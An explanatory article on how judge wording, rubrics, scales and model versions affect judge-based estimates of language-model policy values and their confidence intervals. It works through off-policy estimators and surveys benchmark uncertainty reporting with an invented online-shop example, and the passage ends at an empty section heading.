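# How Judge Wording, Rubrics and Model Versions Change Estimated Policy Values

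## What is a judge-based estimate of a policy's value?

A judge-based estimate of a policy's value is the average score that one language model, the judge, gives to the responses of another. The policy is the model being evaluated, together with its prompt and settings, treated as a rule that turns a request into a response. Developers use these estimates to choose between models or prompts, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive.

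The statistics come from off-policy evaluation, which predates language models and studies how well one decision rule would do when the only data come from another. Website operators wanted to know how a new way of choosing advertisements would perform without trying it on visitors, and medical researchers had the same question about treatments. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) analyses a version in which a system sees some context, picks an action and learns the reward of that action only. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava and Jain, 2024) applies off-policy evaluation to language models. It uses lists of responses that one policy produced and people re-ranked to estimate how well a different policy would agree with human preferences, without a further human study.

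### Valuing policy B from the logs of policy A

For example, an online shop might run its support assistant on policy A. The shop has logged 10,000 customer requests with A's replies. Support staff have read a random 1,000 of these replies and marked each 1 if it solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. Each mark is a human label, and each request with its reply is an item. Someone proposes policy B, which uses the same model with a prompt that asks for fuller answers. The shop wants to know whether B solves more problems than A, but it has no labelled replies from B.

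What the shop wants is the policy value, the average score a policy's responses would receive over a stated population of requests. In the notation of off-policy evaluation, with requests and responses in place of contexts and actions,

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $D$ is the population of requests, and $y$ is a response. The term $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ answers $x$ with $y$, $r(x,y)$ is the response's score, called the outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

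Suppose, for example, that every reply is either short or long. Policy A writes long replies to 20 percent of requests, and policy B writes them to 80 percent. Short replies solve 50 percent of problems and long replies solve 70 percent. A's value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, and B's is 0.66. The shop doesn't know B's value and has to estimate it.

The simplest estimator is the direct method. The shop has B answer the logged requests afresh, predicts a score for each new reply, and averages the predictions:

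$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(x_j,\tilde y_j)$$

$N$ is the number of requests, $x_j$ is the $j$-th request, $\tilde y_j$ is B's new reply to it, and $\hat r$ is the predicted outcome. If the predictions average 0.5 for short replies and 0.9 for long ones, the estimate is 0.82, well above the true 0.66. The direct method fails when the predictions are wrong for the kind of reply that the new policy writes. Dudík and colleagues explain that people often build the predictor without knowing which policy it will be used to evaluate, so it may be accurate only for replies that the new policy rarely writes.

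Importance weighting needs neither predictions nor new replies. It reuses the labelled items from A and counts each one more or less heavily according to how much likelier the reply is under B:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_B(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_A(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

$n$ is the number of labelled items, $y_i$ is A's logged reply to request $x_i$, $r_i$ is its label, and $w_i$ is its weight. A long reply gets the weight 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a short one gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With 800 short and 200 long replies among the labelled items, the estimate is (800 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 200 × 4 × 0.7)/1,000 = 0.66, the correct value. The method requires that A could have written anything B might write. It fails when A rarely writes such replies, because a few items with very large weights then determine the result.

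This is the normal case with real text. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so small differences multiply. If B gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5 percent higher than A does, the weight is about 17,000. Many providers also do not reveal these probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, computed weights for four policies against a logging policy. One was a clone of the logging policy, with the same model and prompt but a different random seed, so its weights should all have been close to 1. Its effective sample size (the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision) was only 26 percent of the log. For the three policies that did differ, it was below 1 percent.

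The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds a weighted correction from the labelled items:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat r(x_j,\tilde y_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The final bracket is the prediction error on a labelled item. In the shop example, the predictions are 0.2 too high on long replies, so the correction is 200 × 4 × (−0.2)/1,000 = −0.16, and the estimate drops from 0.82 to 0.66. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the estimate would still have been 0.66. This property is called double robustness, because the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right. Statisticians had used the idea for decades before *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to choosing actions from logged data.

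The estimate fails when both the predictor and the weights are wrong. If the shop believed that A wrote long replies 40 percent of the time, the weight on a long reply would be 2 instead of 4, and the correction would remove only half of the error, giving an estimate of 0.74. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that the estimate can also fail for long texts, because when almost all the weights in a finite sample are close to zero, the correction nearly vanishes and the predictor's bias remains. Prediction-powered inference, a popular related method, sets every weight to 1. This works if the labelled replies come from the policy under evaluation, but in the shop it would give 0.78, because A writes too few of the long replies on which the predictions are wrong.

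Off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that nobody can run the new policy. With language models, as Landesberg and Narayan observe, running B is usually cheap and grading its output is the expensive part, which is why the direct method on fresh replies is so common. Users also sometimes choose the model themselves, and raw averages then mislead, because a reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate it more kindly. The shop's log avoids this problem because every customer got A. For logs where users did choose, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, together with a replay of each model on stored requests, is enough to recover the values under the paper's assumptions. The large log then only makes the estimate more precise.

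### Two roles for the judge

A language model used as a scorer, or judge, can supply either of two quantities. It can supply the outcome $r$, which means the shop has decided that a better policy is one that scores higher with this judge. Or it can supply $\hat r$, a prediction of the label a staff member would give, while real labels exist for some of the items.

A judge's average score means different things depending on whether the score is the outcome itself or a prediction of the staff label. Suppose the predictions above are judge scores, so that the judge's average for B is 0.82. If the judge's score is the outcome, 0.82 is B's value. If the staff label is the outcome, 0.82 is an estimate that is 0.16 too high. Suppose someone then rewords the judge's instruction so that long replies average 0.6 instead of 0.9. B's value falls to 0.58 if the judge's score is the outcome, but stays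 at 0.66 if the staff label is, because only the prediction has changed. In the second case, a doubly robust estimate with correct weights would be 0.66 before and after the rewording, though real data may not always allow this. Later results on judge sensitivity, and on what can repair it, depend on which outcome is used.

Published work uses judge scores both as the outcome and as predictors of the outcome, though not always explicitly. Jin and Syrgkanis use them as the outcome in their summarisation benchmark, which covers 48 news articles and 20 candidate models. A judge scored one summary for each pair of article and model on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. They defined each model's true value from those scores, weighted for four types of user. Xiang and colleagues use judges as predictors. Their outcome is whether a person preferred a response to one from a pool of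 opponents, so a policy's value is its win rate with people. The judges' verdicts stand in for the missing human labels in comparisons that nobody labelled.

Landesberg and Narayan distinguish the judge's score, $S$, from the label it should predict, $Y$. In practice they expect $Y$ to come from human raters or business measures, but in their main experiment it came from a second, more expensive language model, run at a setting that makes its scores vary from one call to the next. Their results therefore show how well a cheaper judge predicts a more expensive one, but not how well the more expensive judge predicts people's ratings.

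Judges that pick the better of two responses can also fill either role. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's value as the probability that people prefer its response to one from a reference policy, and derives all three estimators for that quantity. An outside preference model can serve as $\hat r$ without changing the formulas.

### The parts of a judge specification

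A judge specification consists of all the choices that determine the judge's behaviour: the model version, the instruction, the rubric (the written criteria for scoring), the scale, the sampling settings and the score parser (the rule for extracting a number from the judge's reply). The table gives an invented specification for the shop. The judge receives the text in the rows marked "prompt", in order from top to bottom.

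| Part | Where it sits | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | outside the prompt | the provider's snapshot of 1 June 2026 |
| Instruction | prompt | You are reviewing replies from an online shop's support assistant. Assess the reply below. |
| Rubric | prompt | A good reply solves the customer's problem, states the shop's rules correctly and does not ask for details the customer has already given. |
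| Scale | prompt | Give a whole number from 1 (no help at all) to 5 (problem solved). |
| Output format | prompt | Explain your view in two sentences, then write "Score:" and the number. |
| Item | prompt | the customer's request and the assistant's reply |
| Sampling settings | outside the prompt | temperature 0, one call per item, at most 200 tokens |
| Score parser | outside the prompt | take the number after "Score:", subtract 1 and divide by 4; if there is none, drop the item |

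Only the item changes from call to call. Real prompts look similar. The basic prompt in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tells the model to act as an impartial judge, lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10, with no text after the rating. *JudgeMoE* (2026) varies the wording between datasets but keeps the output format constant, to separate the effects of scale and score extraction from other effects.

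Model versions need precise names. A snapshot is one frozen version, usually with a date in its name, and an alias is a name that the provider may point to a new version. Landesberg and Narayan give dated snapshots for both of their models. *Taming Variability* (2025) describes the judge's other settings in unusual detail: temperature 0.2 (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words), a 0–100 scale with one decimal, three worked examples of how to use the scale, and a rubric that gives correctness 60 percent of the weight. Its judge sees only the first sentence or the final-answer field of each response, cut to 16 tokens, so a judge that read the whole response would be scoring something different even with the same rubric.

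The scale and the parser depend on each other. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) uses one template for grading student answers and changes only the sentence about the score, which offers five, three or two labels. In every version 0 means correct, but 2 means partially correct in the five-label version and incorrect in the three-label version. The numbers are category labels, so a parser that averaged them would produce a meaningless result.

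The parser can change the result substantially. In *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the parser clips scores that exceed the permitted maximum and removes a check from the total if it cannot read the judge's reply. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows how much the treatment of unreadable replies can matter. A judge worked through a checklist for each of 210 responses, and a response passed if it had at least five elements. The accuracy of the pass decisions was 0.928 over the responses with readable verdicts. With the same replies, accuracy was 0.852 when unreadable verdicts counted as rejections and 0.795 when they counted as errors. The study used a single judge and scored each response once, so the exact figures may not carry over.

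### Three possible targets

Once the specification is explicit, "the value of B" can refer to at least three quantities. The target, which statisticians call the estimand, is the exact quantity that an estimate should approach. $J_s(x,y)$ denotes the score that the judge gives under specification $s$.

One target is the mean score under a single specification, $V_s(B)=\mathbb{E}[J_s(x,y)]$, where the mean is over requests and B's replies. For the shop's original judge, it is 0.82. This is the natural target when a system will keep using the same judge, for instance to check each reply automatically. It is also what an ordinary confidence interval estimates, since the interval holds $s$ constant.

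Another target is the mean over a stated set of $K$ specifications, $\bar V(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_{s_k}(B)$. If the shop would accept three wordings of the instruction, and B's mean scores under them are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.70, this target is 0.70. The idea comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that treats raters and test forms as samples from a larger collection. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats its three families of prompts as examples from a universe of commonly used strategies. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) models each score as a sum of contributions from the system, the item, the judge and their combinations, and takes the system as the thing to measure. The target depends on which specifications someone chooses to include and how much weight each one gets. With only the last two wordings, the shop's figure would be 0.64.

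The remaining target is the mean human label, $V_H(B)=\mathbb{E}[h(x,y)]$, where $h(x,y)$ is the label a person would give. In the shop it is 0.66. Averaging over judges is not enough to recover it, because all the judges may favor long replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its error framework covers how reliable scores are across judges and prompts, but leaves the judge's correctness to be checked against outside data.

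This target itself depends on which raters are chosen and what question they answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) recruited people online to rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences and found that these raters agreed only imperfectly. For another task, on accuracy, the reference labels came partly from a consensus of judges.

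## Why does a standard confidence interval leave out the judge?

The usual confidence interval for a judge-based estimate is calculated from the spread of the scores in one sample. If the shop scores $n$ of B's replies and the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95 percent interval is the average score plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. All $n$ scores come from the same judge specification, and their spread reflects how the replies differ. If another wording had moved every score up or down by the same amount, the spread would be the same.

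### Item sampling and specification

Suppose the shop lists the specifications it would accept, picks one at random, and scores a random sample of $n$ items with it. Researchers disagree about whether a specification can count as a random draw, but the assumption puts both sources of uncertainty on one scale. By the law of total variance, the variance of an estimate equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the group averages. Here a group consists of all the studies the shop could run under one specification $s$:

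$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat V\mid s)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat V\mid s]\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\tau^2$$

Within one specification, the estimate is an average of $n$ independent scores, so its variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The average estimate over many such studies is $V_s(B)$, B's value under that specification. The specification variance, $\tau^2$, is the variance of $V_s(B)$ across the listed specifications. The shop's three wordings give values of 0.82, 0.58 and 0.70, so $\tau$ is about 0.098. Using ten times as many items would cut $\sigma^2/n$ to a tenth but would not change $\tau^2$.

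Disagreement between judges adds to $\tau^2$ only when it shifts the average score. Two judges can disagree about many individual replies and still give the same average, if each scores some replies lower than the other does and the differences cancel out. This disagreement is part of $\sigma^2$, and its effect on the estimated average shrinks as the sample grows.

Since only one of the two terms shrinks, a source of variance that looks minor for single scores can account for most of the variance in the average. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives an example from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions on which a judge scores each model's answers. Differences between questions were the largest source of variance in single scores, but at the paper's default setting, differences between judges accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in the benchmark average.

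### What bootstrapping and repeated calls measure

Many evaluators compute their intervals with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw $n$ items, with replacement, from the items already scored, compute the average of each sample, and take the spread of these averages as the standard error. The bootstrap cannot estimate $\tau$, because every resampled score still comes from specification $s$. If a stricter wording lowered every score by exactly 0.05, each resampled average would also be 0.05 lower, and their spread would stay the same. More resamples only make the estimate of $\sigma^2/n$ more precise.

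Repeating the judge's calls at the same settings measures a different quantity, the judge's inconsistency with itself. With $R$ calls per item, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{call}}^2}{nR}+\tau^2$$

where $\sigma_{\text{item}}^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_{\text{call}}^2$ is the variance between repeated calls on one item. Repetition lets the shop estimate the call variance and average it away. It leaves $\tau^2$ alone, since every repeat uses the same model, wording, rubric and scale.

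Even with a frozen model version and temperature 0, a judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) changed its verdicts on close items from one run to the next. The paper recommends at least five runs per judge, and intervals that account for both the variation between runs and the benchmark's limited set of prompts. Such an interval includes the first two terms above but omits the third. A reader who sees five runs could easily believe that the study tested the judge's influence on the result, when it tested only the judge's repeatability.

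Repeated calls to a judge can also mislead when they return stored copies of earlier replies. This happened in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, whose experiments ran through a gateway that stored replies. At first, 99.8 percent of the repeated calls returned an exact copy of an earlier reply, so the judges looked perfectly consistent until response identifiers revealed the copies.

A study with one specification can't estimate $\tau$, because it contains only one draw from the distribution whose spread is $\tau$. Solomon Messing, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore asks for at least two wordings to estimate the variance due to wording.

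### How coverage falls as the sample grows

The cost of the omission depends on the target. Suppose that the target is $\bar V(B)$, the mean over the listed specifications, and that the specification effects follow a normal distribution. The estimate then misses the target by an error with variance $\sigma^2/n+\tau^2$, but the interval only reaches $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ to either side. Its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which it contains the target, is

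$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+n\tau^2/\sigma^2}}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $\tau$ is zero, the result is 95 percent. Otherwise coverage falls as $n$ rises.

Suppose $\sigma=0.4$, a plausible spread for scores between 0 and 1, and $\tau=0.03$, so that a typical change of specification shifts the average by three points out of a hundred. That shift is much smaller than in the shop's example.

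| Items | Usual interval | Interval that includes $\tau$ | Coverage of the value under the specification used | Coverage of the mean over specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 0.078 | ± 0.098 | 95% | 88% |
| 400 | ± 0.039 | ± 0.071 | 95% | 72% |
| 1,000 | ± 0.025 | ± 0.064 | 95% | 55% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.008 | ± 0.059 | 95% | 20% |

With 100 items the omission hardly matters, because item sampling is still a larger source of error than the judge. The two sources are equal at $n=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, about 178 items. With 10,000 items the usual interval is only about a seventh as wide as it should be. Going from 100 to 10,000 items lowers the estimate's standard error from 0.050 to 0.030, but the usual interval shrinks faster than that, so it increasingly understates the error.

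Messing found the same pattern in a simulation that omitted three factors (wording, temperature and judge model) with roughly equal effects. With one randomly chosen configuration, the usual interval covered the target in 45 percent of studies with 20 items and 5 percent of studies with 2,000. The formula above gives 48 and 5 percent for the same variances. Coverage rose to about 52 percent when the simulated studies used several wordings and the analysis included them. Adding several judges raised it to about 84 percent, and adding several temperatures raised it to the intended 95 percent. Messing chose the variances to make the effect clear, so these figures don't show its usual size. On three real tasks, coverage ranged from 49 to 93 percent.

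Coverage can also fall as the sample grows when judges differ in reliability. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) simulated judges who compared models in pairs, with 500 datasets for each setting. A standard ranking model that treated every judge as equally reliable had coverage below 95 percent. The shortfall grew with the number of comparisons because the intervals shrank while the bias in the estimates stayed constant. A model that estimated each judge's reliability kept coverage near 95 percent with shorter intervals.

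### An interval for a narrower question

Coverage in the fourth column of the table stays at 95 percent for any number of items because the usual interval is correct for $V_s(B)$. If the shop wants to estimate $V_s(B)$, adding $\tau$ would make the interval too wide. But it is a mistake to read the usual interval as a statement about B's quality under any reasonable judge.

The same distinction exists for tests that need no judge. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the particular questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider set of questions they might have come from (generalized accuracy). In its results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions. Both intervals are correct, but a reader has to know which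 kind of accuracy each one describes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which corrects judge scores with a small set of trusted labels, advises readers to interpret the intervals in its main case study narrowly. They reflect the split between labelled and test items, the small number of labels and, for some estimators, repeated runs of the judge. The paper does not list a change in the judge's wording or model among these sources of uncertainty. Applying the intervals to questions outside the test also requires assuming that the test items represent a larger population.

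If the target is the mean human label, the interval's centre may be wrong by a fixed amount, and coverage can fall to zero. Landesberg and Narayan computed ordinary intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repetitions of their experiment, and none contained the true value, which came from a more expensive model. With their benchmark's 4,961 prompts and $\sigma=0.4$, the standard error is below 0.006, so a constant error of 0.03 would make almost every interval miss. This result is not evidence about $\tau$, because a judge can be wrong by the same amount under every wording, and including $\tau$ in the interval would not correct that error.

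### What cancels when two policies are compared

Developers more often want to know which policy is better than how good one policy is, and for that question part of the judge's influence disappears. Let $\delta_s(A)$ and $\delta_s(B)$ be the amounts by which specification $s$ raises or lowers each policy's value relative to its mean over specifications. When the same specification scores both policies, the difference between their values is

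$$V_s(B)-V_s(A)=\big[\bar V(B)-\bar V(A)\big]+\big[\delta_s(B)-\delta_s(A)\big]$$

If a stricter wording takes 0.05 off every reply, $\delta_s(A)$ and $\delta_s(B)$ both fall by 0.05 and the comparison does not change. Only the part of the shift that differs between the policies, the policy-by-specification interaction, remains in the comparison.

In the shop, the rewording that lowered the score for long replies from 0.9 to 0.6 affects both policies, but B writes four times as many long replies as A. B's average therefore falls by 0.24, from 0.82 to 0.58, while A's falls by 0.06, from 0.58 to 0.52. Only 0.06 of B's drop cancels when we subtract A's average from B's, so B's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06. The true lead, based on the staff labels, is 0.12.

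If the two policies' specification effects have the same standard deviation $\tau$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the leftover standard deviation is

$$\tau_D=\tau\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\tau=0.03$ and $\rho=0.8$, this is about 0.019, which is still nearly two thirds of the original standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.5, $\tau_D$ would equal $\tau$, so there would be no reduction.

The coverage formula also applies to a comparison of two policies, with $\tau_D$ in place of $\tau$ and the standard deviation of the item-by-item score differences in place of $\sigma$. If that standard deviation is also 0.4, the usual interval for the difference covers the mean difference over specifications in 92 percent of studies with 100 items, 84 percent with 400 and 31 percent with 10,000. If two policies tie on average over the specifications, one of them would therefore come out significantly better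 in 69 percent of studies with 10,000 items.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* compared pairs of samples from the same system, whose true difference is zero, and the usual protocol found a significant difference in only 2.5 percent of cases. This shows that the intervals handle sampling noise properly, but it doesn't contradict the point that they leave out the judge. Two samples from one system have the same style, length and typical faults, so a change of judge affects both equally. The correlation is 1 and the interaction is zero by construction, so the check cannot show how the intervals perform for two different systems that are equally good on average.

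For different systems, the same study measured a sizeable interaction. Nine judges scored 42 or more systems on a 0–5 scale, using four sets of items. Resampling only the items gave margins of ±0.34 to ±0.49 points. When the interaction was also counted as error, the smallest difference a single judge could reliably detect was 0.58 to 1.24 points, or 1.3 to 2.8 times those margins. Adding items helped little. On questions from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark described below, the detectable difference fell from 0.58 points with 30 items to 0.41 with 805, and no number of items would bring it below about 0.40.

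These figures depend on the panel, which included one outdated judge and one that the author chose because it was weak. With six current judges, the interaction was smaller on every item set. It almost vanished in a smaller experiment in which the judge picked the better of two responses instead of scoring each. $\tau_D$ therefore has to be measured in each setting, but adding more items will not reduce it.

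The cancellation also requires that the same specification score both policies. Suppose the shop compares B's score from this week with A's score from last spring, and the provider has since pointed the judge's alias to a new model. If the two specification effects are unrelated, the standard deviation of their difference is $0.03\times\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.042, which is larger than the 0.03 for a single policy. The specification effect also doesn't cancel when a policy has to pass a fixed mark, such as a safe-response rate of 80 percent. Messing gives separate error formulas for comparisons and fixed marks, and the effect of wording on all items drops out of only the comparison formula.

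### What benchmarks put in their intervals

In April 2026 Messing published a survey of which sources of variance thirteen widely used evaluations include in their reported uncertainty. Three are studies that use language models to label text, and the other ten are benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks score answers automatically, one, Chatbot Arena, relies on human votes, and four use language models as judges.

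| Benchmark | Judge | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo with one prompt, comparing each response with a reference response | standard error for the sample of items |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 with one template per item, scoring 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10 | none |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 Turbo with one template, comparing responses to 500 requests with a baseline model's, in both orders | bootstrap interval over items |
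| AILuminate v1.0 | a fixed group of models that flag unsafe responses | a method for bounds based on the judges' error rates; the public leaderboard shows only a grade |

None of the four includes the judge's wording, the choice of judge model or the policy-by-specification interaction in its interval. AILuminate comes closest, because its bounds allow for the chance that the judges call a safe response unsafe or the reverse, but they treat the group of judges as fixed. Messing's two tables are inconsistent about whether AILuminate accounts for the sampling of items. MT-Bench's code also names the judge by an alias, so scores from different months may come from different judges, whose specification effects need not cancel.

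Leaving out the judge affects how people compare benchmarks. Arena-Hard's developers report that 87.4 percent of model pairs have non-overlapping confidence intervals on Arena-Hard, against 22.6 percent on MT-Bench. These intervals hold the judge fixed, so the percentages show how well each benchmark separates models under its own judge. Adding items to a benchmark could raise its percentage even if another judge would score the same responses differently.

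Newer benchmarks report more, but mostly about repeated runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, called its one judge ten times on each of 200 instances per task. The resulting 95 percent intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, so the paper advises readers to compare models by broad tier rather than exact rank. Those intervals don't include disagreement between different judges, which the paper examined separately.

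The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of answers from each model and had a panel of three judges grade each set three times. Chance in the models' answers caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much spread as chance in the grading, and the headline interval is based on the answers. No two judges reproduced the full panel's verdicts, which the paper takes as evidence that every judge contributes and that the majority verdict is stable. The finding also suggests that replacing a judge could change the scores, but rerunning the same panel cannot show by how much.

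Chatbot Arena has also changed its reporting, although it has no judge model to leave out. It now lists each model's rank with a rank spread, the best and worst ranks consistent with all the models' intervals. LMArena has released new ranking code that computes the intervals from a closed formula.

Papers that use judged benchmarks often give no interval. *Ask Which, Not How Good* examined 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that compare systems by judge scores. About 91 percent named the judge model, but only 46 to 67 percent reported any uncertainty, and about 20 percent said whether they had run the evaluation more than once. In September 2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable* described intervals that include judge variance as almost absent from the literature.

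A few sources now report a separate result for each judge. *CyclicJudge* lists every model's mean score and 95 percent interval under five judges. In May 2026 the Arena-Hard leaderboard gave Google's Gemini 2.5 a win rate of 79.0 percent, plus or minus 2, under one judge and 49.1 percent, plus or minus 2.5, under another. Each interval may well be correct for its own judge, but neither includes the difference of about thirty points between the two win rates.

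## How much does rewording the judge's instruction matter?

Rewording a judge's instruction usually changes some of its verdicts, even when the meaning stays the same. The effect on a policy's value is less certain, because most studies count changed verdicts but do not report the change in the average score. Rewording differs from changing the rubric or scale, which changes the judge's task.

### Changed verdicts and changed averages

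Suppose the shop's judge marks each reply 1 or 0. A new wording raises a share $u$ of the marks from 0 to 1 and lowers a share $d$ from 1 to 0. Then

$$\text{flip rate}=u+d,\qquad \text{shift in policy value}=u-d$$

If 100 of 1,000 marks change, 50 in each direction, the average stays the same. If 90 rise and 10 fall, the average goes up by 0.08. A 10 percent flip rate can therefore shift the average by anything from −0.10 to +0.10.

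Flips that balance over the whole population add only sampling error, as do disagreements between judges that cancel out. With a flip rate of 10 percent and 1,000 replies, this error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1/1{,}000}$, or 0.01. A shift in one direction adds to the specification variance $\tau^2$.

When comparing two policies, the flips have to balance within each policy's replies. Suppose the new wording raises the marks of 10 percent of long replies and lowers those of 10 percent of short ones. The average over an equal mix of A's and B's replies does not change. But A's estimated value falls by 0.06 because it writes mostly short replies, and B's rises by 0.06 because it writes mostly long ones. B's lead over A therefore grows by 0.12, which is as large as its true lead.

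Two sets of scores can also correlate strongly when one is consistently lower than the other. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, checked its safety judge by rewording the prompt and correlating the old scores with the new ones. If the new wording had lowered every score by 0.2, the correlation would have been perfect.

### Agreement across 25 judges

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed test, which gave 25 judges 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. The judges decided whether 250 statements were correct, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages in 250 cases, and picked the better of two responses in 130.

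Each task had five wordings of the instruction, and each item used two of them. For the statements, one pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The text being evaluated stayed the same.

The study sent each wording to the judge twice to account for ratings that vary even when the prompt is identical. It then subtracted the rate of agreement on identical prompts from the rate of agreement between the two wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, gave the same coherence rating in 99.8 percent of cases when the prompt was identical and in 79.2 percent when the wording changed, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

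| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | 6.2 to 33.2 |
| Factuality | yes or no | 5.7 points | 1.2 to 14.0 |
| Preference | A or B | 4.5 points | 0 to 13.1 |
| Relevance | A or B | 3.4 points | −0.8 to 11.4 |

These figures leave out 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task, because the judge agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time in those cases.

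Much of the large loss on coherence comes from rating it on a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into two categories, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4 points, which is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most of the changed ratings had moved by a single point.

The 25 judges come from eight vendors, one of which supplied seven, and models from one vendor may share the same sensitivities, so the judges can't be counted as 25 independent pieces of evidence. After allowing for this, the study established a loss of more than two points for coherence and factuality, but not for preference or relevance. The authors chose two points as the threshold for practical importance after seeing the first judge's results.

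Among three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's model family, stability did not rise steadily with size on any task. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, and Llama 4 Scout was the least stable. The sample contains few flagship models and none from OpenAI.

The authors also assume that their wordings are equivalent. An automatic check confirmed that the wordings in each pair called for the same set of answers and that none reversed the question, but no person or model rated whether they meant the same thing. The authors had reason to check for reversals, because they had withdrawn an earlier version of the study in which judges given one wording had to say whether a response contained errors. "Yes" then meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere, so judges that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict themselves.

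### From agreement to policy values

*JudgeSense* reports agreement but not average scores, so the shift in the mean is unknown. On the yes-or-no task, the flip rate puts an upper limit on that shift. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 4.4 percent of its factuality verdicts, so the share of statements it marked correct can't have moved by more than 4.4 points over the wordings tested. For Magistral Small, a model from Mistral, the limit is 19.6 points.

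The factuality results are equally compatible with no shift and with a shift of about four points, the typical difference between two specifications in the earlier coverage example. The released logs contain every verdict, so a researcher could calculate the direction of the flips. Estimates for individual pairs of wordings would be rough, because even the larger tasks have only about 25 items per pair.

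Some flips do cancel by design. When a judge compares two responses, a new wording may make it favour whichever response comes second. In the blog post *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, reports that eight models preferred the second response about 61 percent of the time, and that small changes to the phrasing or the labels moved this preference by 5 to 10 points or more. The post gives few details of the method.

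If an evaluator shows the judge every pair in both orders and averages the results, as *JudgeSense* does when it measures accuracy, a change in the judge's position preference largely cancels out. But if the new policy's response always comes second, the same change directly shifts its win rate. A wording effect of 5 to 10 points could then be larger than the difference between two policies.

Unreadable replies can also produce a one-way shift. On the relevance task, the parser couldn't read 32.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies for one set of wordings and 12.2 percent for the other. Some wordings did not tell the judge to answer with a single letter.

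Suppose the shop had a judge with the same problem, its parser counted unreadable verdicts as failures, and 70 percent of the readable ones were passes. The policy's value would be 0.47 under the first set of wordings and 0.61 under the second, even if the judge's assessment of each reply stayed the same. Sonnet was an extreme case, since most judges in the study produced few unreadable verdicts. Sonnet also refused about a quarter of the relevance requests, which concerned medical texts. A new wording can change which items a judge refuses, so an average over the remaining items may describe a different set of requests.

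### Why a noisy judge can look less sensitive

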